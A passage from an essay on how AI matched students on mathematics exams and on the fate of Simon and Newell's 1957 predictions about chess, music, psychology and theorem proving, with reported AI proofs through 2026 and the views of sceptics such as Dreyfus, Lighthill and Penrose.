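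Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, both from the second half of 2025, earned passing marks on 86.4% and 76.8% of the problems, respectively. As in the British examinations, results varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned passing marks on every problem in differential equations, where proofs tend to follow a standard method, but on only 27.3% in combinatorics, where proofs often require inventing an object with the right properties.

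A newer model seems to do worse in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 64.5 on 200 undergraduate proof problems and 48.9 on 45 harder ones at doctoral qualifying exam level. But Kong and colleagues had discarded candidate problems that strong models reliably got right, which made low scores more likely. The grading was also strict. An automatic verifier, trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found no fatal error on any reading.

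How well AI appears to do on proofs depends heavily on who grades them. When Gonzalez and colleagues had AI models mark the same proofs as their experts, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them and the experts passed 67.7%. Kong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 62% of the invalid proofs they showed it. Proofs courses teach students to spot flaws in arguments, and even the model that rejected the most invalid proofs in that test missed about a quarter of them.

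Neither group gave its problems to students, so there is no direct comparison. But an average undergraduate would be very unlikely to write acceptable proofs for 86% of a set drawn from graduate textbooks and qualifying examinations, and the human grading in *QEDBENCH* is careful. Late 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for when AI matched college students at proofs in undergraduate coursework. Few undergraduates could begin the ten research problems in the First Proof test, but by June 2026 the best model was solving six or seven of them, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

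### Does a match require consistency?

These dates all rest on average scores or on the total number of problems solved. Someone could reasonably object that a student who has learned to add fractions can do it every time, and that a machine has not matched the student until it can too. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models' scores fell from 96–98% to 86% when the models had to answer easy questions correctly sixteen times in a row.

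Mathematics accounts for little of that fall. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects that partly hid one another. On the mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored sixteen out of sixteen 98.3% of the time. Some other leading models did so less often, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 83.3%. These tasks include sorting lists and editing strings of letters as well as arithmetic, so they test care more than knowledge of mathematics.

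People don't always get them right either. When Kelly and colleagues tested their candidate questions on volunteers, who had pen and paper but no calculator, the volunteers correctly answered 76% of the mathematical and symbolic questions and 84% of the visual ones. The models, by contrast, did worse on the visual questions.

The models also make mistakes differently from a student who has missed a topic, who will probably get every question on it wrong. When one of the twelve best models made any mistake in a group of four similar questions, it usually erred on only one of them and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A teacher therefore could not tell from one wrong answer what such a model doesn't know, and a user could not safely assume after three right answers that the fourth would be right.

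AI has therefore matched college students in exam marks, the measure examiners use. It still differs from them, and a forecast that AI would be reliable wherever a competent student is still lacks good evidence.

| Reading of the claim | Date crossed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calculus, with the formulas typed in | 1961 for most freshman integrals; the 1970s more broadly | SAINT, SIN and Macsyma |
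| School and competition problems in words | 2022 for a weak student; about 2024 for an outstanding one | MATH, with a human comparison on 20 problems; Minerva; the reasoning models of 2024 |
| First-year university examinations | March 2025 | Walker and colleagues: 71.1 against the students' 69.1, marked blind |
| Final examinations across undergraduate subjects | By spring 2025, with no student comparison | Ju and Dong: several models above 90, graded by experts |
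| Gold-medal standard at the IMO | July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think: 35 out of 42, certified by the coordinators |
| The best student at the Putnam | December 2025 without a time limit; not within the six hours | Axiom: 12 of 12 problems, 8 of them in time, checked in Lean |
| Proofs in undergraduate coursework | Probably late 2025, with no student comparison | Gonzalez and colleagues: 86.4% passed, graded by experts |
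| A student's reliability on easy questions | Not established | Kelly and colleagues: 86% for sixteen correct answers in a row; no human took the same test |

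## What became of the four predictions Simon and Newell made in 1957?

None of the four predictions had come true by the deadline of November 1967. A computer beat the world chess champion about 30 years late. A computer first both found and proved an important new theorem in August 2026, about 59 years late. The music prediction probably came true in the 1990s, though its wording makes it impossible to say for certain. Most theories in psychology still do not take the form that Simon and Newell expected.

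| Prediction | Closest approach by 1967 | Came true | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | A program of club strength | May 1997 | About 30 years | Late |
| Discover and prove an important new theorem | A small lemma, with a person's help | August 2026; a proof alone in 1996 | About 59 years; 29 for a proof alone | Late |
| Music that critics value | A few performed pieces | 1990s, on a generous reading | About 30 years | Too vague to judge |
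| Most psychological theories as programs | Programs that modelled problem solving | Only within cognitive psychology, in the 1970s | More than 59 years so far | Not yet |

### Chess

By 1967 the best chess programs played like club amateurs. That January Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, became the first program to enter a tournament against people. It lost four games and drew one. It did better in later events, but it was still far weaker than Tigran Petrosian, the world champion.

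Chess programs then improved for three decades, largely because faster computers let them look further ahead. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. It scored the final position in each line of play using thousands of features, such as king safety, then worked backwards to find the move that held up best against the strongest replies. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings, and the team could adjust the program between games.

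Deep Blue never held the world chess title. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to a mailing list a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Sullivan (1997) noted that no major chess organisation had treated the match as a championship. He still thought the prediction had arguably come true, because most people considered Kasparov the best human player. This is fair, since Simon had added "unless the rules bar it from competition", and the official championship is open only to people. A one-point win over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but after the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006, there was little doubt that the best programs were stronger than the best people.

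Simon was less right about how computers would come to beat the best chess players. He expected heuristic programs to succeed, and the chess program he wrote with Newell and Shaw considered only a few promising moves in each position, as people do. Deep Blue examined nearly every move for several turns ahead and followed the most forcing lines further, which required hardware that nobody had in 1957.

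### Music

Simon had already mentioned in his address the music from the ILLIAC computer. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had programmed it to pick notes at random and throw out any that broke the rules of counterpoint. For part of the last movement of their *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet, the computer chose notes using probabilities that depended on what had come before.

The strongest candidate before the deadline is a group of pieces that the composer Iannis Xenakis produced in 1962 with an IBM computer in Paris. Critics took Xenakis seriously, and musicians still play these works. But he devised the probability formulas the computer followed and edited its output, so most listeners would say that he wrote the music with a computer's help.

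David Cope's program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, did more of the composing. Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began it in the early 1980s. The program cut a composer's works into short fragments, identified each one's function in its phrase, and recombined them into new pieces that kept the composer's characteristic patterns. At a concert at the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach, one by the program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. Most of the audience thought that Bach had written the program's piece and that the computer had written Larson's.

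The concert is good evidence that the program could imitate Bach, but the prediction was about aesthetic value. A skilled imitation may be beautiful and owe most of its beauty to Bach. Cope also chose which of the program's many pieces people heard.

Current systems such as Suno produce whole songs, including vocals, from a short description. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer, 97% could not tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. That is impressive, but the listeners were not critics, and passing for ordinary pop music is a modest artistic standard.

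Simon and Newell did not say which critics would judge the music, how many of them had to agree, or whether they would know that a computer had written it. The last omission matters most, because critics who don't know can judge only the sound, while those who do may reasonably count originality or expression as part of the music's value. The prediction may have come true on time with Xenakis if a few favourable critics are enough, but it may not have come true yet if a settled majority must agree while knowing the origin. Cope's program is the most reasonable choice if one has to pick a date.

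### Psychology

In 1967, the deadline for the predictions, Ulric Neisser published *Cognitive Psychology*, the book that gave the field its name. He compared the psychologist's task to working out how someone had programmed a computer, which is close to what Simon and Newell had in mind. But he thought existing programs fell far short of the complexity of human thought.

Comparing the mind to a computer became routine in research on memory, attention and problem solving over the following decade. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described memory as a set of stores and the processes that control what moves between them. They likened the stores to a computer's hardware and the processes to its programs. This fits the second half of the prediction, which allows qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) fits the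 first half. They wrote programs to solve puzzles and compared each step with what volunteers said while thinking aloud. John Anderson's ACT-R and Newell's Soar later gave researchers general frameworks for building such programs.

Working programs never became the usual way to state a theory, even in cognitive psychology, where most researchers still put their hypotheses in words and test them statistically. From the 1980s, many researchers who built models turned to neural networks, which run on computers but explain behaviour by learned connections instead of written rules. Programs had much less influence in the rest of psychology. Attachment theory, for example, explains how children's bonds with their carers affect them later without referring to programs.

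Sullivan found this prediction hard to assess because psychology is so diverse. But it failed as worded, because Simon and Newell wrote "most theories in psychology", and most of psychology lies outside the areas where their approach took hold. If they had written "most theories of problem solving and memory", the prediction would have come true about ten years late.

### Proving a theorem before 2026

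The closest anyone came to fulfilling the theorem prediction by 1967 was SAM's lemma, a result about lattices, which are a type of ordered structure. In 1966 a program called SAM V derived a formula that the person working with it at a terminal recognised as the key to an open question. The lemma was new but hardly important, and the program had no means of identifying what it had found.

Later programs contributed to much better-known theorems, in different ways. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if countries that share a border must differ. Francis Guthrie proposed it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 at the University of Illinois. They showed that if any maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show,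 for each arrangement, that any map that contained it and needed five colours could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five. There could therefore be no smallest map that needed five colours, which meant that no map needed them.

The checking took over a thousand hours of computer time, and no person could have done it by hand. But Guthrie came up with the statement, and Appel and Haken planned the proof. The computer's work was closer to a very long calculation than to finding a proof. Sullivan groups this proof with the proof that there is no finite projective plane of order 10, which also came down to an enormous search.

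EQP's 1996 proof about Robbins algebras was a bigger step, because the program found the argument. Herbert Robbins, then at Harvard, had asked in the 1930s whether three axioms are enough to produce all of Boolean algebra. Two of them only say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. Writing + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This is easy to check in ordinary logic, but it was hard to show that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from it. Steven Winker had already proved that deriving a simpler condition would be enough, and EQP combined equations until it derived that condition. Some very good mathematicians had failed to answer Robbins's question, though few people outside algebra and logic would call it important. A generous judge could therefore say that a computer had proved an important new theorem by 1996,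 29 years late. But as Sullivan pointed out at the time, the computer did not discover the theorem.

A few programs had done the reverse. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, and Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti proposed conjectures but could not prove anything. AM started with basic ideas about sets and reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, both long familiar to mathematicians. In the 1980s, Graffiti printed new conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines), some of which mathematicians went on to prove.

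In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that Claude had written the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The proof took 11 days and 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem and the basic argument were already known, so this was pure checking and has no bearing on the prediction.

### Navier–Stokes and the October results

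In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems of undisputed importance. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model first settled a fairly famous problem in May, when OpenAI announced the model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever or can develop a singularity, a point at which quantities such as speed become infinite. OpenAI had written its result fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

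It is unclear how much humans contributed to this result. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described his dealings with OpenAI and the progress he had made on the problem with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. They were building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A heated dispute followed over how to divide the credit between the mathematicians and AI. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger version, in which a singularity can arise even when no outside force pushes the fluid.

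The human and AI contributions to OpenAI's next release are much clearer. On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, says that they came from an unreleased model and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its top paid service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each took one prompt to one AI agent. People contributed the questions, the prompts and the published mathematics that the model had learned from, but they did not guide the proofs.

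*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6%. Of the results, 42% had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. McBurnett downloaded the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent (*After the heroes*, 2026).

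The 6% success rate was on major open problems, and very few mathematicians solve even one of those in a career. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for them.

The best-known result in the release concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part runs from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge that keeps narrowing higher up the strip. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

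This means the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ if the full Riemann hypothesis holds. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

### Yang–Mills and VP ≠ VNP

Later in October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof shows that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space plus time). Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

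Five outside experts reviewed and accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but they objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. People therefore supplied the problem and a substantial part of the proof's foundations.

On 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, which Leslie Valiant raised in the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, there is a fast way to calculate the determinant but no known fast way to calculate the permanent.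 The new theorem is that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. Lance Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog, called this the most important result of the year in his field "for now".

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the library has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The library also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge also had an English version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish.

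The argument developed from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. In that version, the task is to show that a curve does not have too many points. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point on the curve. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts as ten zeros, the curve has at most ten points.

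Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages from Alpöge's note, in which he writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that worked in a toy setting, and guided Claude to the right analogous situation. Their work there led them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of these lifts. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain would be √X steps long, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

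Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that Alpöge's expertise played a major part over many rounds of work with Claude, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from simple prompts. The work took him about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting", which understates Alpöge's contribution if his own account is accurate. That account is the main evidence for who contributed what, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Still, the account is specific, and he claims the starting point for himself. It is reasonable to call this a joint proof in which a mathematician chose the direction and the AI did most of the mathematics.

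Volunteers checked the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed four things:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Without this check, a library could redefine a term such as "zeta function" and prove something trivial. Two separate tools compared the statements and found them identical.
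4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. They had not read the argument line by line and did not need to. At the time, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians soon began working out why. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of them filled the main mathematics lecture theatre at Cambridge for a talk by Thorne.

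The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that this one does not. This matters to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true as well as that it is. But Simon and Newell predicted only that a computer would prove a theorem, and an argument in which every step follows from the axioms is a proof in the usual sense. The theorem is also clearly important, because it confirms hundreds of earlier results that began "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

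### Has a computer discovered a theorem?

Proving the Riemann hypothesis meets only the second half of Simon and Newell's "discover and prove", because Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and VP ≠ VNP problems, which were also posed by people.

A less famous result from August 2026 matches better. Anthropic had asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a different theorem, about the distribution of prime numbers, that nobody had given it to prove. Anthropic called this an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied how the work related to earlier research, and Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution,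 but called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

People chose the general subject, and the proof extended other mathematicians' ideas, but the same is true of most human discoveries. A doctoral student who sets out to prove one thing, fails, and proves another has discovered a theorem, even if a supervisor suggested the topic. Much of De Toffoli and Duede's complaint also does not apply to this result, because Alpöge and Furman examined the argument.

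The October result on the zeta function supports the same conclusion. Mathematicians had long wanted to exclude some part of the strip, but the figure of 7/8 came from the model's proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

Earlier candidates are weaker. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, 16 more than the previous record. But one record-breaking example is hardly an important theorem, and people had already posed the question of how large such a set could be.

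Simon and Newell's prediction therefore came true in August 2026, nearly 59 years after its deadline. It would still be unfulfilled if "discover" meant choosing a new subject and finding the questions worth asking in it. That would be a much greater achievement, but their wording does not require it.

### Simon's defence

In 1998 Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology." A computer had beaten Kasparov in 1997, and EQP had solved the Robbins problem in 1996. He could also have cited Cope's music and the large role of computer models in research on thinking. But none of the four predictions had come true on time, and the theorem prediction was only half fulfilled. "Highly successful" is defensible only if forecasters get full credit for naming the right achievements and lose none for getting the dates wrong. By that standard, his case is stronger now than it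 was in 1998.

But the dates were part of the predictions. Simon and Newell gave all four the same ten years. Counting from the 1957 address, those that came true took from about 40 years for chess to almost 69 for the theorem, and the psychology prediction has not yet come true. They had no way to tell which of the four would be hardest, and a forecast should offer at least some guidance on that.

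In his exchange with Rapaport, Simon added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn," apparently about his own readiness to make the predictions again. His reasons in 1957 persuaded him that machines would one day do these things, which most people doubted. But Deep Blue won more through fast hardware than through the selective search he had in mind, and the theorems of 2026 came from models that had learned their heuristics from text.

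## Did the sceptics predict better than the optimists?

The early sceptics were usually closer on dates than Simon, Newell and Minsky, and they saw real weaknesses in the programs of their day. They did much worse when they said that machines could never do something. It is fairer to judge these claims separately, because a writer can be right about what current methods cannot do and wrong about what any method could do, or how soon.

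### Taube and Shannon

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first books attacking AI. His main argument, as Muehlhauser summarises it, was that machine intelligence conflicts with the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is that any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Taube never seems to have answered the obvious objection that brains are intelligent despite the theorem, so machines could be too.

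Taube also argued that translation takes intuition, because words in different languages do not match one for one, and that computers cannot have intuition. He was right about languages, but his argument that computers lack intuition again relied on Gödel's theorem, which has no bearing on how to choose between possible translations of a word. He also seems to have thought that machine learning was impossible, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play checkers.

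Machines now learn and translate, so both of these claims were wrong. Machine translation did disappoint for decades after 1961, but Taube deserves little credit for that, since his argument implied that it would never work. An American advisory committee made a better forecast in 1966. It found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was "in immediate prospect". This was accurate, and it did not rule out later success.

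Claude Shannon's doubts were different, because he accepted that machines could in principle think. He told the 1961 panel that his friend Ed Moore had charted computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains, and had put him "a little left of center", slightly towards the believers. Shannon argued that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can imitate it exactly. But the imitation might be very slow, and somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do.

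Shannon then compared computers and brains as physical devices. One wrong connection usually makes a computer malfunction, while a brain keeps working with many damaged parts. Computers of the time did small operations one after another, while a large share of the brain's cells seemed to be active at once. He concluded that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single component has an identifiable job. It would deal naturally in "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

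This describes a neural network fairly well. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, few of which have a function anyone can state, and it runs on chips that do many operations at once. Shannon's only mistake was thinking that this might take a new kind of machine, since engineers got the same effect with programs on digital hardware.

Shannon has the best record of the doubters of his time, partly because he ruled so little out. He wrote in 1963 that heuristic programming would make remarkable advances in ten or twenty years, which was somewhat optimistic. He was right to expect nothing spectacular from imitations of nerve cells in the same period without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, but he gave no year and warned that prophecies about technology tend to be too conservative.

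### Dreyfus's case against programs that follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when Paul Armer hired him to work at the RAND Corporation for the summer of 1965. Armer did not consider the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the impartial review of AI he had expected, and he delayed publishing it.

Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition: quick early success, followed by very little. His explanation was that people handle information in ways that the programs did not:

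- A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and homes in on a promising area before working out any moves. A program just works out moves.
- A person facing a problem sees which features matter. A program has to find out by trial and error, or its programmer has to say.
- A listener uses the situation to understand an ambiguous sentence, without first settling the meaning of every word.
- People recognise a face or a letter as a whole, without checking a list of features.

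Dreyfus thought AI researchers assumed that the mind works by following formal rules, and that people can put everything they know into such rules. McCarthy answered that a machine might represent all our knowledge in symbols even if people do not store it that way. Dreyfus replied that researchers were treating this hypothesis as an axiom.

Dreyfus diagnosed the problems with the programs of 1965 very well. Programs with hand-written rules stalled, largely because nobody could write down the background knowledge that people use without noticing. He was also right that Simon and Newell's predictions would not come true by 1967.

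Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something, and whether he was right depends on what he meant by "digital computer". He thought that real progress might need an entirely different machine, and cited Shannon as an ally. But Muehlhauser finds that Dreyfus makes clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. If so, the claim has held up well, since the systems that succeeded learn from examples. Taken literally, it is false, because those systems all run on digital computers.

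In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus classed chess and the harder kinds of theorem proving as formal activities, with exact rules but too many possibilities to search. He was surer that programs would fail at tasks without exact rules, such as understanding ordinary language, than at mathematics. But programs managed conversation before mathematics.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and made fun of a leading program that had lost to a ten-year-old. Seymour Papert of MIT then arranged for him to play the program Mac Hack, and in 1967 Dreyfus lost. He complained that he had never said a computer would not play chess, and it's true that his wording described the programs of 1965. But his argument did suggest that programs would not get far by calculating moves without a sense of the whole board, and Deep Blue later played at the highest level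 mostly by doing that. Dreyfus was right about how people play chess, but he concluded too much from it about how well a machine could play by other methods.

AI researchers reacted badly to the report. Papert dismissed a third of it as "gossip". Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating lunch with him at MIT because nobody else in the field would.

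Historians still disagree about whether Dreyfus was right. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly, knew little about the field and deserved to be ignored. Other accounts, such as Daniel Crevier's, credit Dreyfus with being right on many points. Muehlhauser thought he would side with McCorduck, because he expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. But when he read Dreyfus's report, he found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He adds that few AI researchers answered Dreyfus, and that those who did often misstated what he had written.

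Muehlhauser gives this as an overall impression and does not go through the arguments one by one. He also knew how the next fifty years had turned out, and says he cannot be sure that Dreyfus's report would have persuaded him in 1965. Even so, the record supports his view better than McCorduck's. Dreyfus was careless with words and wrong about where machines would struggle most, but his report would have prepared a research planner for the following twenty years better than Simon's forecasts would have.

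### The Lighthill report and its critics

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, and had no stake in AI. In his 1973 report, he divided AI into three kinds of work. Advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text, had practical uses. Computer models of the brain could help psychologists and biologists. He called the third kind, mainly building robots, a bridge because it was supposed to connect the other two.

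Lighthill thought that research meant to bridge automation and the study of the brain had failed. Its methods worked on small artificial problems but broke down on larger ones, which he blamed on the combinatorial explosion. He expected automation and brain research to separate and join the subjects they served, leaving little work that connected the two.

The council printed several replies along with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle category as basic research. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had moved into AI from theoretical chemistry, thought the work was valuable chiefly for what it could teach people about thinking. In a televised debate the same year, Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. His opponents were McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh. McCarthy objected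 in a later review that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also complained that Lighthill's three categories left no room for studying intelligence itself, apart from its uses and from brains.

McCarthy was right that researchers already knew about the problem, but they had not solved it, and Lighthill's diagnosis was correct for the programs of the time. Lighthill was also right about timing, since no general-purpose robot appeared in the following decades. He was less accurate in expecting the field to break up. Language models are used in thousands of applications but did not come out of work on any particular one, and the people who built them were pursuing general methods of the kind he thought unpromising.

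Lighthill's forecast is harder to score than the others because it led to funding cuts that helped make it come true. The British government relied on it when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and did not restore the money until the 1980s. But the cuts cannot explain much of the outcome. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" for AI, and researchers elsewhere, who had plenty of money, did not build a general-purpose robot either.

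### Hofstadter on chess and addition

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that there would be no chess programs that could beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry.

Hofstadter called this a speculation and gave no date, but the prediction has a clear threshold, and Deep Blue's win in 1997 refuted it. He had accepted the point a year earlier, after the machine won its first game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, but now saw that one could play it without deep thinking, the way one can fly without flapping wings.

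Another guess from the same list, that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, has proved much more accurate. He reasoned that its hardware would do arithmetic at great speed, but the level at which it thought might not have access to those calculations, just as people cannot use the calculations their nerve cells perform. This is close to what happened with the language models of 2024 and 2025, which ran on chips that do trillions of sums a second but still made mistakes adding twenty-digit numbers.

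### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose made the sceptics' most ambitious claim about mathematics, arguing in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer can match human mathematicians. He was developing an idea that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961.

Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, and whose rules a computer can apply, and write a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent it cannot prove G. That is exactly what G states, so G is true. Penrose's argument then runs roughly as follows:

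1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the theorems that human mathematicians can in principle prove. Its methods amount to a formal system F.
2. Mathematicians' methods are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false theorem. F is therefore consistent.
3. Mathematicians can know that F is consistent.
4. They can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The program cannot prove G.
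6. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition. No such program exists.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the standard objection to step 3 in 1960, against an older version of the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a mathematician has to know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a short list of axioms. But a program that matched every mathematician would be enormously complicated, and nobody can inspect the billions of numbers in a language model and see that it will never "prove" that 0 = 1.

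Step 2 is open to doubt too, since mathematicians make mistakes. Alan Turing had pointed out in the 1940s that Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a machine that may sometimes be wrong.

Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they would accept beyond doubt after careful thought. He imagined a mathematician who supposes that she is the program F. She trusts her own methods, so she must believe that F is sound, and then she can see that G is true. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that anyone who is certain that all of their own reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction, whether or not they are a computer, so the contradiction does not show that she isn't a computer. Most philosophers and logicians who have written about the argument reject it.

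The theorems of 2026 do not refute Penrose's claim, which was about everything that mathematicians could ever establish in principle. No finite list of successes can test that claim, and Penrose never denied that a computer could prove a particular hard theorem. Gödel's theorem stops a system from proving certain statements, but the Riemann hypothesis is evidently not one of those for Lean, because the proof follows from Lean's axioms.

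Computer proofs do count against the conclusion Penrose drew from the argument. He held that mathematical understanding comes from a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate. If ordinary research depended heavily on that process, computers should have fallen well short of the best mathematicians. But they have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and nobody has produced a theorem that people can prove and programs in principle cannot. Even someone who accepts all six steps of the argument would therefore be unwise to use them to forecast what computers will prove.

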